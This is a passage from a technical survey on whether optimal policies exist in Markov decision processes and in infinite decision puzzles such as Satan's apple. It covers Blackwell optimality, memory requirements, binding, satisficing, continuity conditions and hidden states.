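A Blackwell optimal policy also has the best long-run average. Multiplying a policy's discounted value by 1 − γ gives a weighted average of its rewards, spread more and more evenly over the future as γ tends to 1. For a stationary policy in a finite MDP, this weighted average converges to the long-run average. For any other policy, its limit inferior is at least the limit inferior of the expected running average. A rival with a higher long-run average in the limit-inferior sense would therefore also have a higher discounted value for γ close to 1, which contradicts Blackwell optimality. Mayr and Munday note that finite MDPs have deterministic stationary policies that are optimal for both the limit inferior and the limit superior of the average.

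A policy that maximizes the long-run average reward may not be Blackwell optimal, because finitely many rewards don't affect the average. For example, collecting a single reward of 1 and refusing it both give a long-run average of 0, but only collecting it is Blackwell optimal.

Finiteness also guarantees optimal policies for total reward, provided that the totals are well defined, and for reaching a target or visiting a set infinitely often. In the button example, an agent that keeps waiting in a finite MDP must eventually return to a state it has been in before, where it has the same options, so the offers cannot keep improving forever. The three-state example of Flesch and colleagues, which has no optimal policy, does not contradict this, because it uses an unusual kind of average that distinguishes between steps at which the agent is in the same state. *Beyond discounted returns* (2023)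 shows that with worst-case transition probabilities, Blackwell optimality can fail even in a finite model, because the values of two policies may cross infinitely often.

### Countably many states

When a model has infinitely many states, a better option may always lie ahead. *How to Play in Infinite MDPs* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a ladder. On each rung, the agent can climb higher or step off and try to reach a target. The chance of success approaches 1 as the agent climbs. As in the button example, no policy attains the supremum.

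A finite MDP also has a smallest non-zero value, because it has finitely many states. Proofs that construct an optimal policy often use this fact. *Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2017) shows that it can fail in an infinite MDP, using the example of a gambler who wins each coin toss with probability 0.6 and loses with probability 0.4. A gambler who starts with k coins is eventually ruined with probability (2/3)ᵏ. This probability is positive for every k but approaches zero as k grows, so there is no smallest non-zero value.

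Near-optimal policies for reaching a target can still be stationary. Take any policy whose probability of reaching the target from a given state is within ε/2 of the supremum. This probability is the sum of the probabilities of first reaching the target at step 1, step 2, and so on, so some finite number of steps accounts for all but ε/2 of it. If each state has finitely many possible successors, the agent can visit only finitely many states in that time. We can treat leaving this finite set as failure and use an optimal stationary policy for the resulting finite MDP. This policy is within ε of the supremum in the original MDP. If a state has infinitely many successors, Kiefer and colleagues first replace the choice among them with a chain of simpler choices.

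This gives a different policy for each starting state, but in 1969 Donald Ornstein proved that one deterministic stationary policy can be ε-optimal from all of them. For each state in turn, his proof takes a policy that works well from there and fixes its choices only in the states where it is nearly optimal. Each round lowers the value attainable from the other states only slightly, and the allowed losses shrink fast enough to add up to at most ε. On the ladder, one such policy is to climb to a sufficiently high rung and step off there or on any higher rung.

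The same problem can arise with the long-run average reward if choices are irreversible. Suppose that at level n the agent can either climb to the next level for no reward or settle permanently for a reward of 1 − 1/n per step. Settling later always gives a higher average, but never settling gives 0, so no policy attains the supremum of 1.

If the agent may instead collect 1 − 1/n for a while and then resume climbing, a history-dependent policy attains the supremum. No deterministic stationary policy does, as in the countable MDP from the previous section. One history-dependent policy that works collects n times at level n before moving up. By the time it reaches level k, it has taken about k²/2 steps and earned about 2k less than if it had earned 1 at every step, so its average tends to 1. Mayr and Munday cite a 1983 counterexample in which even randomised stationary policies are not ε-optimal.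 History therefore matters much more for maximising average reward than for reaching a target.

### How much an agent must remember

Visiting a set of states infinitely often can also require memory, even if the policy only needs to be nearly optimal. *Büchi Objectives in Countable MDPs* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the agent has a choice only at the goal state. There it chooses a whole number i, returns to the goal two steps later with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁱ, and otherwise falls into a trap forever.

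An agent that chooses 8 on the first round, 9 on the second, and so on has a total risk below 2⁻⁷, or about 0.008. Starting with a larger number makes the risk as small as we like, but the first round always carries some risk, so no agent attains the supremum of 1. An agent with finite memory has a positive minimum risk per round, so over infinitely many rounds it falls into the trap with probability 1. A step counter is enough to avoid this, because the agent returns to the goal at known times. A variant of the example with finitely many choices in each state also requires infinite memory.

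In this example, one accident is fatal. If the agent can recover from accidents, an optimal policy may exist but still require infinite memory. Kiefer and colleagues describe an agent that must pass through certain good states infinitely often but visit a bad state only finitely often. On each round, it climbs a ladder and leaves through a good state. The higher it climbs before leaving, the less likely it is to visit the bad state before the next round. An agent that climbs one rung further on every round almost surely visits the bad state only finitely often, so it succeeds with probability 1, while every policy with finite memory succeeds with probability 0.

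In 1979, T. P. Hill asked whether a step counter is always enough for an ε-optimal policy when the goal is to visit a set infinitely often. Hill had proved that it is enough when the agent has a choice in only finitely many states. The general question remained open for 40 years, until Kiefer, Mayr, Mahsa Shirmohammadi and Patrick Totzke showed that a step counter is not always enough.

Their counterexample is a sequence of ever larger trees. Inside each tree, the agent repeatedly chooses between a safe move and a risky one, which leads towards a goal state but has a small chance of causing permanent failure. The agent must take some risks to visit any goal state, but if it always takes them, it will almost surely fail. Under a good policy, the agent takes risks until it has visited one goal state in the current tree, then plays safe until the next tree.

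The agent needs one bit to remember whether it has already visited a goal state in the current tree, because it cannot work this out from its state and the time. Every policy based only on the state and the time succeeds with probability 0, while policies with one bit of memory can succeed with probability arbitrarily close to 1. A step counter and one such bit are always enough for this goal, and also for the wider class of goals about recurring states. If an optimal policy for the same goal exists, it needs no memory, so it can be simpler than an ε-optimal policy in an MDP that has no optimal policy.

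Long-run averages require a different kind of memory. Mayr and Munday study agents that maximise the probability that the limit inferior of the average reward per step is at least 0. They prove that a step counter and a reward counter, which records the total reward so far, are together enough for ε-optimal policies, and for optimal policies when they exist. Neither counter is enough alone, even with any finite amount of extra memory.

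A construction in *Strategy Complexity of Mean Payoff, Total Payoff and Point Payoff Objectives* (Mayr and Munday, 2021) shows why a step counter may not be enough. It chains together blocks in which the agent first receives a random reward and then chooses how much to give back. Giving back more than it received eventually pulls the average below 0, while giving back less exposes the agent to an unnecessary risk of permanent loss, so it must give back exactly what it received. The number of possible amounts grows from block to block, so no finite memory can keep track of them, but a reward counter can.

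| Goal in an MDP with countably many states | Memory that suffices for ε-optimal policies | Memory that suffices for optimal policies, if any exist |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a set once | None | None |
| Visit a set infinitely often | Step counter and one bit | None |
| Keep the limit inferior of the average at 0 or more | Step counter and reward counter | Step counter and reward counter |
| Keep the limit inferior of the total at 0 or more | Step counter and reward counter | Step counter and reward counter |

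For totals, the reward counter alone is enough if every state has finitely many possible successors. For averages, that restriction does not help.

### An agent that keeps postponing

An agent can also wait forever even when an optimal plan exists at every step. Lattimore and Hutter's agent with a two-step horizon counts only the current reward and the next. If stopping at steps 1, 2, 3, … gives rewards of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, …, its best plan at step t is to wait once and then stop, for a reward of (t + 1)/(t + 2). But at the next step its best plan is again to wait, so it never stops.

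The agent with the two-step horizon behaves just like an undiscounted agent that keeps waiting to press a button, but the two rank fixed plans differently. At step 1, the agent with the two-step horizon values stopping at step 2 at 2/3 and stopping at step 3 at 0, because step 3 is beyond its horizon. At step 2, it values them at 2/3 and 3/4, so it has reversed its preference without learning anything new. An undiscounted agent values them at 2/3 and 3/4 at both steps, so its preferences are consistent, but no plan attains the supremum of its values, which is 1.

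The agent with the two-step horizon always has an optimal plan at each step, because only two rewards count and it therefore has finitely many relevant plans to compare. But the policy it follows takes the first action of a different plan at every step. Under the agent's weights at step t, this policy is worth 0, while the best plan is worth (t + 1)/(t + 2). The agent is therefore time-inconsistent, and proving that an optimal plan exists at each step does not rule this out.

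Consistent weights solve the problem in the same environment. With geometric discounting and γ = 0.9, the agent plans to stop at step 3 for a reward of 3/4, and stopping is still optimal when it reaches that step. Another agent has a finite horizon that does not move. It gives equal weight to every reward up to step 100 and none to later ones, so it waits until step 100 and collects 100/101.

Small inconsistencies do limited harm. Lattimore and Hutter measure the loss by the agent's original weights. They bound it by the sum of the step-to-step changes in the agent's weights, up to a time after which little reward remains. Rounding errors in geometric weights therefore cause little loss. With a two-step horizon, however, the agent gives full weight to a previously ignored reward at every step, so the changes add up quickly. Game-playing programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead also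 have a moving horizon, but Lattimore and Hutter think serious postponement is rare among them, presumably because few games offer a reward that keeps growing while the player waits.

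## What to choose when every policy can be improved on

In 1983 the philosopher John Pollock asked when to drink a bottle of EverBetter wine, which improves every day and never spoils. Kowalczyk (2020), in *Persons, Populations, and Value*, describes its owner as an immortal connoisseur. Waiting another day is always better than drinking now, but a connoisseur who always waits never drinks. As with the button that gives more reward the later the agent presses it, no policy is optimal. The connoisseur still has to do something, and philosophers disagree about what a rational agent would do.

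### Paying to wait

A connoisseur who waits forever only misses the wine, but endless delay does much more harm in Trumped, a puzzle that Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) discuss in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*. Donald is in Purgatory, and God offers him two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant, so he accepts. At the end of the day in Hell, God offers him two more days in Heaven if he first spends another day in Hell, and he accepts again. If he stopped after n days in Hell, he would get 2n days in Heaven and come out n days ahead. But he accepts every offer, so he spends eternity in Hell.

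Arntzenius and colleagues think that Donald makes an obvious mistake by judging each offer by itself, since a day in Hell is worth it only if he eventually turns an offer down. The puzzle also leaves out facts he would need, such as whether God will make another offer after a refusal. They therefore devised a harder case, in which the agent considers her other choices and still ends up badly off.

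### Satan's apple

Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many slices, and Eve may take whichever she likes. She eats every slice she takes, but if she takes infinitely many, she must also leave the Garden of Eden. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) gives the slices utilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and subtracts 10 for expulsion.

| Slices Eve takes | Utility |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
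| The first | 0.5 |
| The first ten | 0.999 |
| All but the first | −9.5 |
| All | −9 |

Satan advises her to think about one slice at a time:

1. Whatever Eve does about the other slices, she does better to take slice 1 than to leave it.
2. If taking a slice is better whatever she does about the others, she ought to take it.
3. The same holds for slice 2, slice 3 and every other slice.
4. So she ought to take them all.

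The first premise is true. If Eve takes finitely many other slices, slice 1 adds 0.5 and carries no penalty. If she takes infinitely many others, she has to leave anyway, and slice 1 still adds 0.5. Taking every slice is the only choice that Eve cannot improve by changing her mind about a single slice. Blackwell's one-action-at-a-time test, which needs continuous payoffs, therefore approves only this choice, although it leaves her nine units worse off than taking nothing.

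### All at once or one slice at a time

Suppose first that Eve must choose her whole set of slices at once. Arntzenius and colleagues then reject the second premise, and they explain its appeal with an example about clothes. If your green trousers go better than any other pair with whatever else you might wear, your best outfit must include them, since otherwise you could improve it by changing trousers. That reasoning is sound for a finite wardrobe, where some outfit is best. Eve has no best set, because it would have to contain every slice, and taking every slice is worse than taking none. Satan's argument therefore fails, since the step from "better whatever else she does" to "she ought to do it" requires that a best set exist.

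Suppose that Satan offers the slices one by one, at ever shorter intervals, finishing within two minutes. What Eve should do depends on how she thinks each choice affects later ones. If she is confident that taking slice 1 would lead her to take all the others, and that refusing it would lead her to refuse them all, she should refuse. If she is sure that her present choice has no influence on later ones, she can treat those as fixed, and taking the slice is better. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that in this case rationality requires Eve to take every slice, even though she can foresee the outcome.

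To make this easier to accept, Arntzenius and colleagues replace Eve with infinitely many advisors in separate cubicles, each deciding about one slice and wanting only what is best for her. No advisor can affect what the others do, so each should say yes. An evidential decision theorist, who judges an act by what it is evidence for, might disagree, because if the advisors think alike, one refusal is a sign that the others are refusing too. Arntzenius and colleagues do not accept this as a reason, since they are causal decision theorists, who count only what an act brings about.

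Planning to take a million slices and then stop does not help Eve either. When Satan offers the next slice, taking it is still better than refusing, and nothing forces her to keep to the plan.

Eve would benefit from being able to bind herself by making a commitment that she cannot later undo. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he expected the Sirens to distort his values. Eve's values never change and her reasoning is never at fault, but she needs to bind herself as much as he did. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that an agent who is ruined because she cannot bind herself is unlucky rather than irrational.

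The rope has to be extremely strong. They credit Jamie Dreier with observing that even a constant, independent one-in-ten-million chance of slipping at each slice is too high, because over infinitely many slices Eve will slip infinitely often with probability 1. She is safe only if the chances shrink fast enough to have a finite sum, for example by halving with each slice.

### A loop that closes at infinity

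Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, call the common feature of such puzzles "discontinuity at infinity". The policy "take the first n slices" has utility 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which rises towards 1 as n grows. These policies converge to "take every slice", but its utility is −9, a drop at the limit that upper semicontinuity rules out.

Bartha and colleagues compare the result to intransitive preferences, which most decision theorists consider irrational. The usual argument against such preferences is the money pump. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice*, Alex prefers computer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a dollar for each improvement. After three trades, Alex has the original computer again but is three dollars poorer.

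Eve's preferences contain no such loop, because each set of slices has a single utility. But suppose she starts outside the Garden with every slice. She would rather be in the Garden with only the first slice, so she pays a small fee to switch. She would rather have the first two slices than the first, the first three than the first two, and so on, and she makes each of these exchanges for free. After infinitely many exchanges, she is again outside the Garden with every slice, but without the fee she paid.

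With finitely many steps, only intransitive preferences can make every step an improvement and the last option worse than the first. The encyclopedia gives the example of Warren Quinn's self-torturer, who wears a device with 1,001 settings and receives $10,000 each time he permanently moves up one. He can't feel the difference between adjacent settings, so he prefers each setting to the one before it, yet he prefers the lowest setting to the agony of the highest. Eve's preferences are transitive, unlike his, but she can still lose money. Bartha and colleagues conclude that money-pump arguments are invalid unless binding or some other solution works.

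Kowalczyk thinks that this goes too far, and distinguishes two ways of completing the story. In one, Eve enjoys the Garden until one o'clock and then, if she has accepted every slice, vanishes from it. The outcomes along the way approach nearly all of the apple and a secure place in the Garden, rather than expulsion, but that limit is not one of the available outcomes. In the other version, each slice brings forward the time at which she must leave, to half past one, then a quarter past, and so on. The outcomes then converge to expulsion, and Kowalczyk blames Eve's preferences, since she will give up almost all her remaining time in the Garden for a sliver of apple.

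Kowalczyk's missing outcome and Bartha and colleagues' discontinuity describe the same failure. Eve's policies form a compact space, so one of them would be optimal if her utility were continuous. But her utility drops at the limit, so the utilities she can obtain include 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, but not 1.

### Settling for nearly the best

A common response is satisficing, which means choosing an option that is good enough rather than requiring a best one. Under Meacham's proposal, an agent must still choose a best option if one exists. If none exists, the agent may choose any option whose utility is within some tiny distance of the least upper bound, or above some huge number if utilities have no upper bound. In the bounded case, any ε-optimal policy is therefore permissible. With a tolerance of 1/1,000, Eve may stop after ten slices, which leaves her 1/1,024 short of the least upper bound.

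Eve's preferences don't determine that tolerance, and a smaller one would always serve her better. Using a percentage doesn't help unless utility has a natural zero. Kowalczyk compares this to an instruction to set a thermostat to 30% of the boiling point of water, which is 30°C if calculated in Celsius but about 17.5°C if calculated in Fahrenheit. A fixed threshold can also leave a satisficer without guidance. If anything from $0 up is good enough, but the menu contains only the amounts from −$100 up to, but not including, $0, then nothing on it is good enough and no option comes closest to the threshold.

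Roy Sorensen raised a different objection, originally to Pollock's suggestion that anything is permissible when there are infinitely many options. Suppose an agent may choose $5 from the menu $1, $2, $3 and so on. If every option except $5 and $6 is then removed, the agent may still choose $5 even though $6 is available, because removing other options should not make a permissible choice impermissible. Kowalczyk points out that the same reasoning applies to any amount, and therefore counts against any rule that permits something from the full menu.

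A satisficer can respond in two ways. The first is to apply the same tolerance to every menu. An option within 0.001 of the supremum of a large menu is also within 0.001 of the best option in any smaller menu that contains it, so removing other options never makes it impermissible. However, the agent may sometimes choose the slightly worse of two options. The second is to adopt Meacham's rule, which requires the better of two options and therefore allows removals to change what is permissible. If utilities have an upper bound, the agent loses no more than the tolerance either way, which seems a small loss to accept for having an answer. Without an upper bound, the loss has no limit, and Sorensen's objection still applies in full.

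### Binding, and acting as if bound

Binding drops a different assumption, that Eve must leave her later choices open. Pruss (2022), in *A principle about infinite sequences of decisions*, calls Satan's apple perhaps the most vivid of the many paradoxes of this kind. Elsewhere, Pruss recommends choosing between strategies in such cases and then sticking to the chosen one. But there is no best number of slices for Eve to bind herself to, so she also needs a tolerance to decide where to stop.

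Arntzenius and colleagues excuse standard decision theory on the ground that it leads only agents who cannot bind themselves to disaster. Meacham objects that an agent who can bind herself has more options and so faces a different problem. The theory's success in that problem does not justify its advice to agents who cannot bind themselves. Meacham notes that omniscience would be useful too, but nobody excuses a decision rule for failing everyone who lacks it.

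The excuse also weakens the case for causal decision theory, which Arntzenius and colleagues hold. In Newcomb's problem, an excellent predictor has put a million dollars in one box only if it foresaw that you would take that box alone, and a second box always holds a thousand. Causal theorists take both boxes and usually end up poorer than evidential theorists, who take one. Causal theorists can reply with other cases in which evidential theorists do badly. In the examples Meacham examines, however, evidential theorists would do well if they could bind themselves beforehand, so by the standard of Arntzenius and colleagues those cases do not count against evidential theory. Newcomb's problem still counts against causal theory, because if the prediction was made before the agent's birth, binding cannot help a causal theorist.

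Under Meacham's alternative, cohesive decision theory, an agent should do whatever she would have bound herself to do at the outset, given her initial beliefs and values, even if she had no way to bind herself. In Satan's apple, the theory permits Eve to stop but doesn't require it. Each slice is part of some nearly optimal strategy that stops later, so Eve could justify each choice by such a strategy and still take every slice. To be sure of stopping, she must follow one such strategy throughout. Meacham notes that theories of planning by Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen do require this, at least of an agent who has already made a plan.

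Arntzenius and colleagues reject rules that judge a whole sequence of choices in addition to the individual choices. They argue that people face one decision at a time, and that a rule about the sequence gives them no motive when they make each decision. The dispute is therefore about whether having made a plan is itself a reason to refuse the next slice when taking it would make the outcome better.

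### Leaving it to chance

An agent who cannot justify any particular stopping time might choose one at random, but this gains nothing when the supremum is finite, as in the button example.

In problems where stopping later is always better, any rule that eventually stops, whether fixed or random, can be improved by waiting one more step before stopping. An agent that ignores everything after a fixed step n does stop, but n + 1 would have been a better choice than n, so choosing n raises the same problem. The simplest example is an offer to name any number and receive that much utility. No answer is best because there is no largest number.

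Randomising achieves more when utility has no upper bound. Suppose the reward for stopping at step t is t, and the agent tosses a fair coin at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, stopping at the first heads. The expected reward is 2 × 1/2 + 4 × 1/4 + 8 × 1/8 + …, which is an infinite sum of ones. The agent therefore stops with probability 1 and has an infinite expected reward, while any fixed stopping time gives a finite one. Half the time, the agent collects only 2. Waiting one more step after the first heads would add 1 to the reward in every case, but the expectation would still be infinite, so comparing expected utilities does not show that the second rule is better.

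Randomising also doesn't solve the problem of temptation, because an agent whose coin has just landed heads still does better to wait. Meacham doubts that real agents generally have suitable random devices. Giving them one changes the problem, just as giving them the power to bind themselves does.

### Ruling the preferences out

Another response denies that a rational agent could have such utilities, or that decision theory should cover such cases. Arntzenius and colleagues call this a "craven line of retreat" and would use it only as a last resort, because such restrictions look ad hoc. One popular restriction, a ban on unbounded utility, would also exclude preferences that seem sensible. They give the example of a Methuselah who would pay a dollar for any chance of living longer, however small, if the number of extra years were large enough. Only an unbounded utility function can represent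 that preference.

Bounding utilities would not solve Eve's problem, since hers all lie between −10 and 1. Banning the completion of infinitely many actions would not help either. In one game, a player starts with one unit and may keep tossing a fair coin. Heads triples the winnings, while tails ends the game with nothing. Each toss multiplies the expected winnings by 1.5, so a player who maximises expected winnings never quits and almost surely leaves with nothing, after two tosses on average.

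For agents with finitely many actions and percepts, a continuous utility function would be enough to guarantee an optimal policy, as it is for Wyeth and Hutter's version of AIXI. But requiring continuity rules out Eve's preferences. Her utility could be continuous only if taking the first n slices became nearly as bad as expulsion for large n, and in Satan's story it does not. Defenders can answer that no one ever observes infinitely many choices, so preferences that depend on them make no practical difference. This answer works better for Eve's puzzle, since Rubio (2017) observes in *God Meets Satan's Apple* that if she eats slowly enough, she can go on forever without ever having eaten infinitely many slices. It works less well for St Peter's offer, a puzzle by Bartha and colleagues that Rubio also describes. A newcomer earns one day in Heaven for each mark made in an endless notebook,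 but has to make the marks in Hell. Someone who keeps making marks forever never leaves Hell, and suffers this day by day.

### When no choice is the rational one

The last response accepts the preferences and gives up only the assumption that every menu contains a permissible option. Kowalczyk leans towards treating such problems as rational dilemmas, in which every choice is impermissible, but considers the assumption safe for compact menus. This response keeps the principles that removing other options does not make a permissible choice impermissible and that one must choose the better of two options.

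In support, Kowalczyk describes an agent who chooses a number of days in Paradise and can then add one more day for a small fee. Whatever number the agent picks, the extra day is worth the fee, so the agent pays for a day it could have chosen for free at the start. If no first choice is permissible, the theory at least never recommends a course that ends this way.

*A paradox for supertask decision makers* (Bacon, 2011) gives a separate reason to think that rationality can require more than an agent can do. In its puzzles, an agent can respond rationally to any single choice in an infinite sequence but not to all of them, even when the decisions are independent.

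The drawback is that "impermissible" applies equally to an Eve who takes ten slices and an Eve who takes them all. Arntzenius and colleagues avoid this by ranking the options without calling any of them rational outright. If God lets you choose any finite number of years to live, and more years are always better, then asking for two is better than asking for one, and three is better still. When utility has an upper bound, they add the vague advice to pick a very large number.

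They admit that this leaves unclear what would cause a person to ask for one lifespan rather than another. They compare the chooser to Buridan's ass, which stands between two equally attractive bales of hay and will eat one rather than starve. But the ass has no reason to prefer the other bale, whereas someone who asks for a thousand years always has a reason to have asked for more.

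## Infinitely many actions or observations

With infinitely many actions, even a single decision can lack a best option, as in the earlier examples of naming a whole number n to earn 1 − 1/n and choosing a number a strictly between 0 and 1 to earn a. Models in engineering and economics often have infinite action sets, since a steering angle, a dose or a price can take any value in a range. Sensor readings can too, so the set of observations may also be infinite. An optimal policy can still exist in such models, but guaranteeing one requires stronger conditions.

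### Compact sets of actions

Adding the missing endpoint gives the second example an optimal action, because on the closed interval from 0 to 1 the reward a has its maximum at a = 1. But suppose the action is how far to extend a robot arm, and the reward is still a except at full extension, where the arm jams and the reward is 0. The supremum is still 1, and again no action attains it. The set of actions is now compact, but the reward is not upper semicontinuous, because it approaches 1 as a approaches 1 and then drops to 0 at a = 1.

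Compactness depends on which actions count as close together, which we can partly choose. For example, we could make the whole numbers compact by treating 2, 3, 4, … as converging to 1. But the reward 1 − 1/n would then rise towards 1 along the sequence and drop to 0 at its limit, so it would not be upper semicontinuous. No other choice would make the set compact and the reward upper semicontinuous, because those two conditions together guarantee a maximum, and this problem has none.

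An agent that faces this choice repeatedly, with discounting, can still easily act nearly optimally. With γ = 0.9, the supremum of the discounted return is 10. An agent that always names n falls short of this by 10/n, so always naming 1,000 is 0.01-optimal.

The compactness proof for finite action sets uses a list of all histories. Such a list still exists if there are countably many percepts, but it may not if there are infinitely many actions, because a history includes the agent's past actions as well as its percepts. Under a deterministic policy, the percepts determine the past actions, so we can treat the policy as a function of percept sequences alone. If there are countably many percepts and the action set is a compact metric space, these functions again form a compact space. If the probability of each percept also varies continuously with the actions so far, the value of a policy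 is continuous, and the earlier proof shows that an optimal policy exists.

The proof fails when there are uncountably many percepts, because a sequence of policies may then have no subsequence that converges at every observation. Suppose the agent observes a number x between 0 and 1 and must answer 0 or 1, and let the nth policy answer with the nth binary digit of x. For any subsequence of these policies, there is an x whose digits at those places alternate between 0 and 1, so the answers at that x do not converge.

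Randomised policies form a compact space again under a weaker notion of convergence, known as the Young topology. For instance, if x is uniformly distributed, its distant digits behave on average like tosses of a fair coin, so the expected reward of the nth policy converges to that of an agent that tosses a coin. *Controlled Diffusions under Full, Partial and Decentralized Information* (Pradhan and Yüksel, 2023) uses this topology to prove that optimal policies exist for systems that evolve in continuous time under random noise, including systems run by several controllers who observe different things.

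### Choosing state by state

The more common approach looks for a best action in each state. Light (2023), in *The Principle of Optimality in Dynamic Programming*, gives a short proof for discounted MDPs with bounded rewards. For any bounded function f of the state, let

Q(s, a, f) = r(s, a) + γ · E[f(next state)],

and let Tf(s) be the supremum of Q(s, a, f) over the actions available in state s. Applying T to two functions shrinks the largest difference between them by a factor of at least 1/γ, so T has exactly one fixed point, which is the optimal value function V.

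Suppose that in each state the agent chooses an action whose Q(s, a, V) is within ε(1 − γ) of the supremum. It loses at most ε(1 − γ) at each step, so its total discounted loss is at most ε(1 − γ)(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε. If it can choose an action that attains the supremum in every state, it loses nothing and its policy is optimal. The proof leaves open whether a maximising action exists in each state and whether the separate choices combine into a policy with a well-defined value. The second question depends on measurability.

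With countably many states, any combination of choices has a well-defined value, so bounded rewards are enough for a stationary ε-optimal policy to exist, even with infinite action sets and no continuity. Harrison (1972), in *Discrete Dynamic Programming with Unbounded Rewards*, allows unbounded rewards as long as the expected reward at the next step differs from the current reward by a bounded amount. A stationary ε-optimal policy then exists, and if there are finitely many actions, so does a stationary optimal one.

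### Two kinds of continuity

A maximising action exists if Q(s, a, V) is upper semicontinuous in a and the set of actions is compact. We can assume that the immediate reward is upper semicontinuous in a. It is harder to ensure this for the future value, which depends on V, which we do not know in advance, and on how the distribution of the next state changes with the action.

That distribution can change continuously in two senses. Probability distributions converge weakly if the expectation of every bounded continuous function converges, and setwise if the expectation of every bounded measurable function does. Setwise convergence is the stronger condition. For example, if the next state is certain to be 1/n, its distribution converges weakly to certainty that the state is 0 as n grows. But the probability that the state is exactly 0 is 0 for every n and 1 under the limiting distribution,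 so the distributions don't converge setwise.

Each sense of continuity comes with its own set of conditions. Yu (2020), in *Average Cost Optimality Inequality for Markov Decision Processes with Borel Spaces*, traces both sets to Manfred Schäl's work on average costs, and the same pair serves for discounted rewards:

| | Setwise version | Weak version |
|---|---|---|
| Next-state distribution | Continuous in the action, for each state | Continuous in the state and action together |
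| Reward (bounded) | Upper semicontinuous in the action | Upper semicontinuous in the state and action together |
| Actions available in each state | A compact set | A compact set that does not suddenly shrink at a limit of states |

The setwise version requires no continuity in the state, because under setwise convergence the argument works for any bounded measurable V. Under weak convergence, it works only if V is upper semicontinuous. The weak version therefore needs conditions on how rewards and transitions vary with the state, to ensure that T preserves upper semicontinuity and that V is upper semicontinuous.

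A two-step problem shows that an optimal policy may not exist when transitions are only weakly continuous and the reward is discontinuous. The agent first chooses a target a from 0 to 1 and lands exactly on it. Its reward is then its position s if s is below 1 and 0 otherwise. The landing point changes weakly continuously with a, but the reward drops at s = 1, so no target is best. If the landing point is instead uniformly distributed within 0.1 of the target, its distribution changes setwise continuously with a. The expected reward is then continuous in a despite the drop, so an optimal target exists. The expected reward equals a up to a = 0.9 and falls beyond that because the growing risk of overshooting outweighs the gain from aiming higher, so the best target is 0.9.

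Inventory control has examples of both setwise and weak continuity. A shop with stock x orders an amount a and then meets a demand D, which leaves x + a − D. If D has a probability density, a slightly larger order changes the probability of every set of stock levels only slightly, so the setwise version applies. If the demand is certain to be 5 units, the next stock is exactly x + a − 5, and its distribution changes continuously with the order only in the weak sense. The weak version covers any distribution of demand, but it requires the shop's costs to depend on the stock level without harmful jumps.

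Action sets do not need to be compact if extreme actions are expensive enough. The shop could order any amount, but it can ignore orders that cost more than they could ever save. *Average-Cost Markov Decision Processes with Weakly Continuous Transition Probabilities* (2012) proves that a stationary optimal policy exists under weak continuity and a condition of this kind on costs. It also shows that a stationary policy is optimal exactly when it takes a cost-minimising action in every state.

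*Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) uses weak and setwise conditions for agents that must also keep other discounted costs within limits. A stationary optimal policy still exists, but it may have to randomise. Suppose that γ = 1/3 and that the agent can spend 1 to earn 1 at each step, with a limit of 3/4 on its expected discounted spending. Without randomising, it cannot spend at the first step without breaking the limit, and spending at every later step earns only 1/3 + 1/9 + … = 1/2. By spending with probability 1/2 at every step, it earns 3/4. The earlier argument that an agent never needs to randomise fails here because a randomised policy can meet the limit even if some of the deterministic policies it mixes would break it.

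### Hidden states

An agent that cannot see the state has to act on its belief, the probability distribution over states given its history. If the agent has finitely many actions and observations, the compactness proof covers this case, because policies in that proof depend only on histories. With infinite sets, the usual method is to treat the belief as the state of a new MDP. Feinberg, Kasyanov and Zgurovsky (2014), in *Partially Observable Total-Cost Markov Decision Processes with Weakly Continuous Transition Probabilities*, explain that an optimal policy for the new MDP gives an optimal policy for the original problem. The weak conditions must then hold for beliefs, and they can fail even if the original problem looks continuous.

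Feinberg and colleagues credit Huizhen Yu with an example that has only two states. The state never changes, and the agent starts by giving each state probability 1/2. It chooses a sensor setting a between 0 and 1. In state 1 the sensor always reads 0, and in state 2 the reading is uniformly distributed between 0 and a. As a shrinks to 0, the distribution of readings converges weakly to a reading of 0 in both states. But for every a above 0, the agent almost surely learns the state from one reading, while at a = 0 it learns nothing.

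This becomes a problem without an optimal policy if choosing setting a reduces the agent's reward by a, and the agent receives a reward of 1 at the next step if it names the state correctly. With γ = 0.9, a setting a > 0 is worth 0.9 − a and a = 0 is worth 0.45. The supremum is 0.9, and no setting attains it. If the agent could see the state, choosing a = 0 would be optimal.

Setwise continuity of the readings doesn't help. In another example from Feinberg and colleagues, the agent chooses a setting 1/n or 0. In state 1 the reading is always uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. In state 2 at setting 1/n, it is uniform on half of that interval, cut into alternating stripes of width 1/2ⁿ, and at setting 0 it is uniform on the whole. The probability of any fixed set of readings converges as the stripes get finer. But an agent with perfect eyesight can always tell whether a reading lies in a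 stripe:

| Reading at setting 1/n | Probability | Belief that the state is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| In a stripe | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Between stripes | 1/4 | 0 |

It can therefore name the state correctly with probability 3/4 at every setting 1/n, but only with probability 1/2 at setting 0.

Both examples violate continuity in total variation. This condition requires that, as the state and action approach a limit, the largest gap between the probability of any set of readings and its probability at the limit shrinks to zero, even if a different set has the largest gap at each step. Feinberg and colleagues prove that beliefs change weakly continuously if readings are continuous in this sense and state transitions are weakly continuous. If the costs also meet the usual conditions, there is an optimal policy that depends only on the belief.

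If there are countably many possible readings, it is enough for the probability of each one to vary continuously. The belief after a particular reading can still jump, but only where the probability of that reading falls to zero. Feinberg and colleagues illustrate this with a sensor whose setting runs from −1 to 1. Starting from even odds, the reading 1 leaves the agent 99% sure of state 1 if the setting is −0.01 and 99% sure of state 2 if it is +0.01. The jump does not matter because that reading has only about a 0.5% chance at either setting, and the chance falls to zero as the setting approaches 0.

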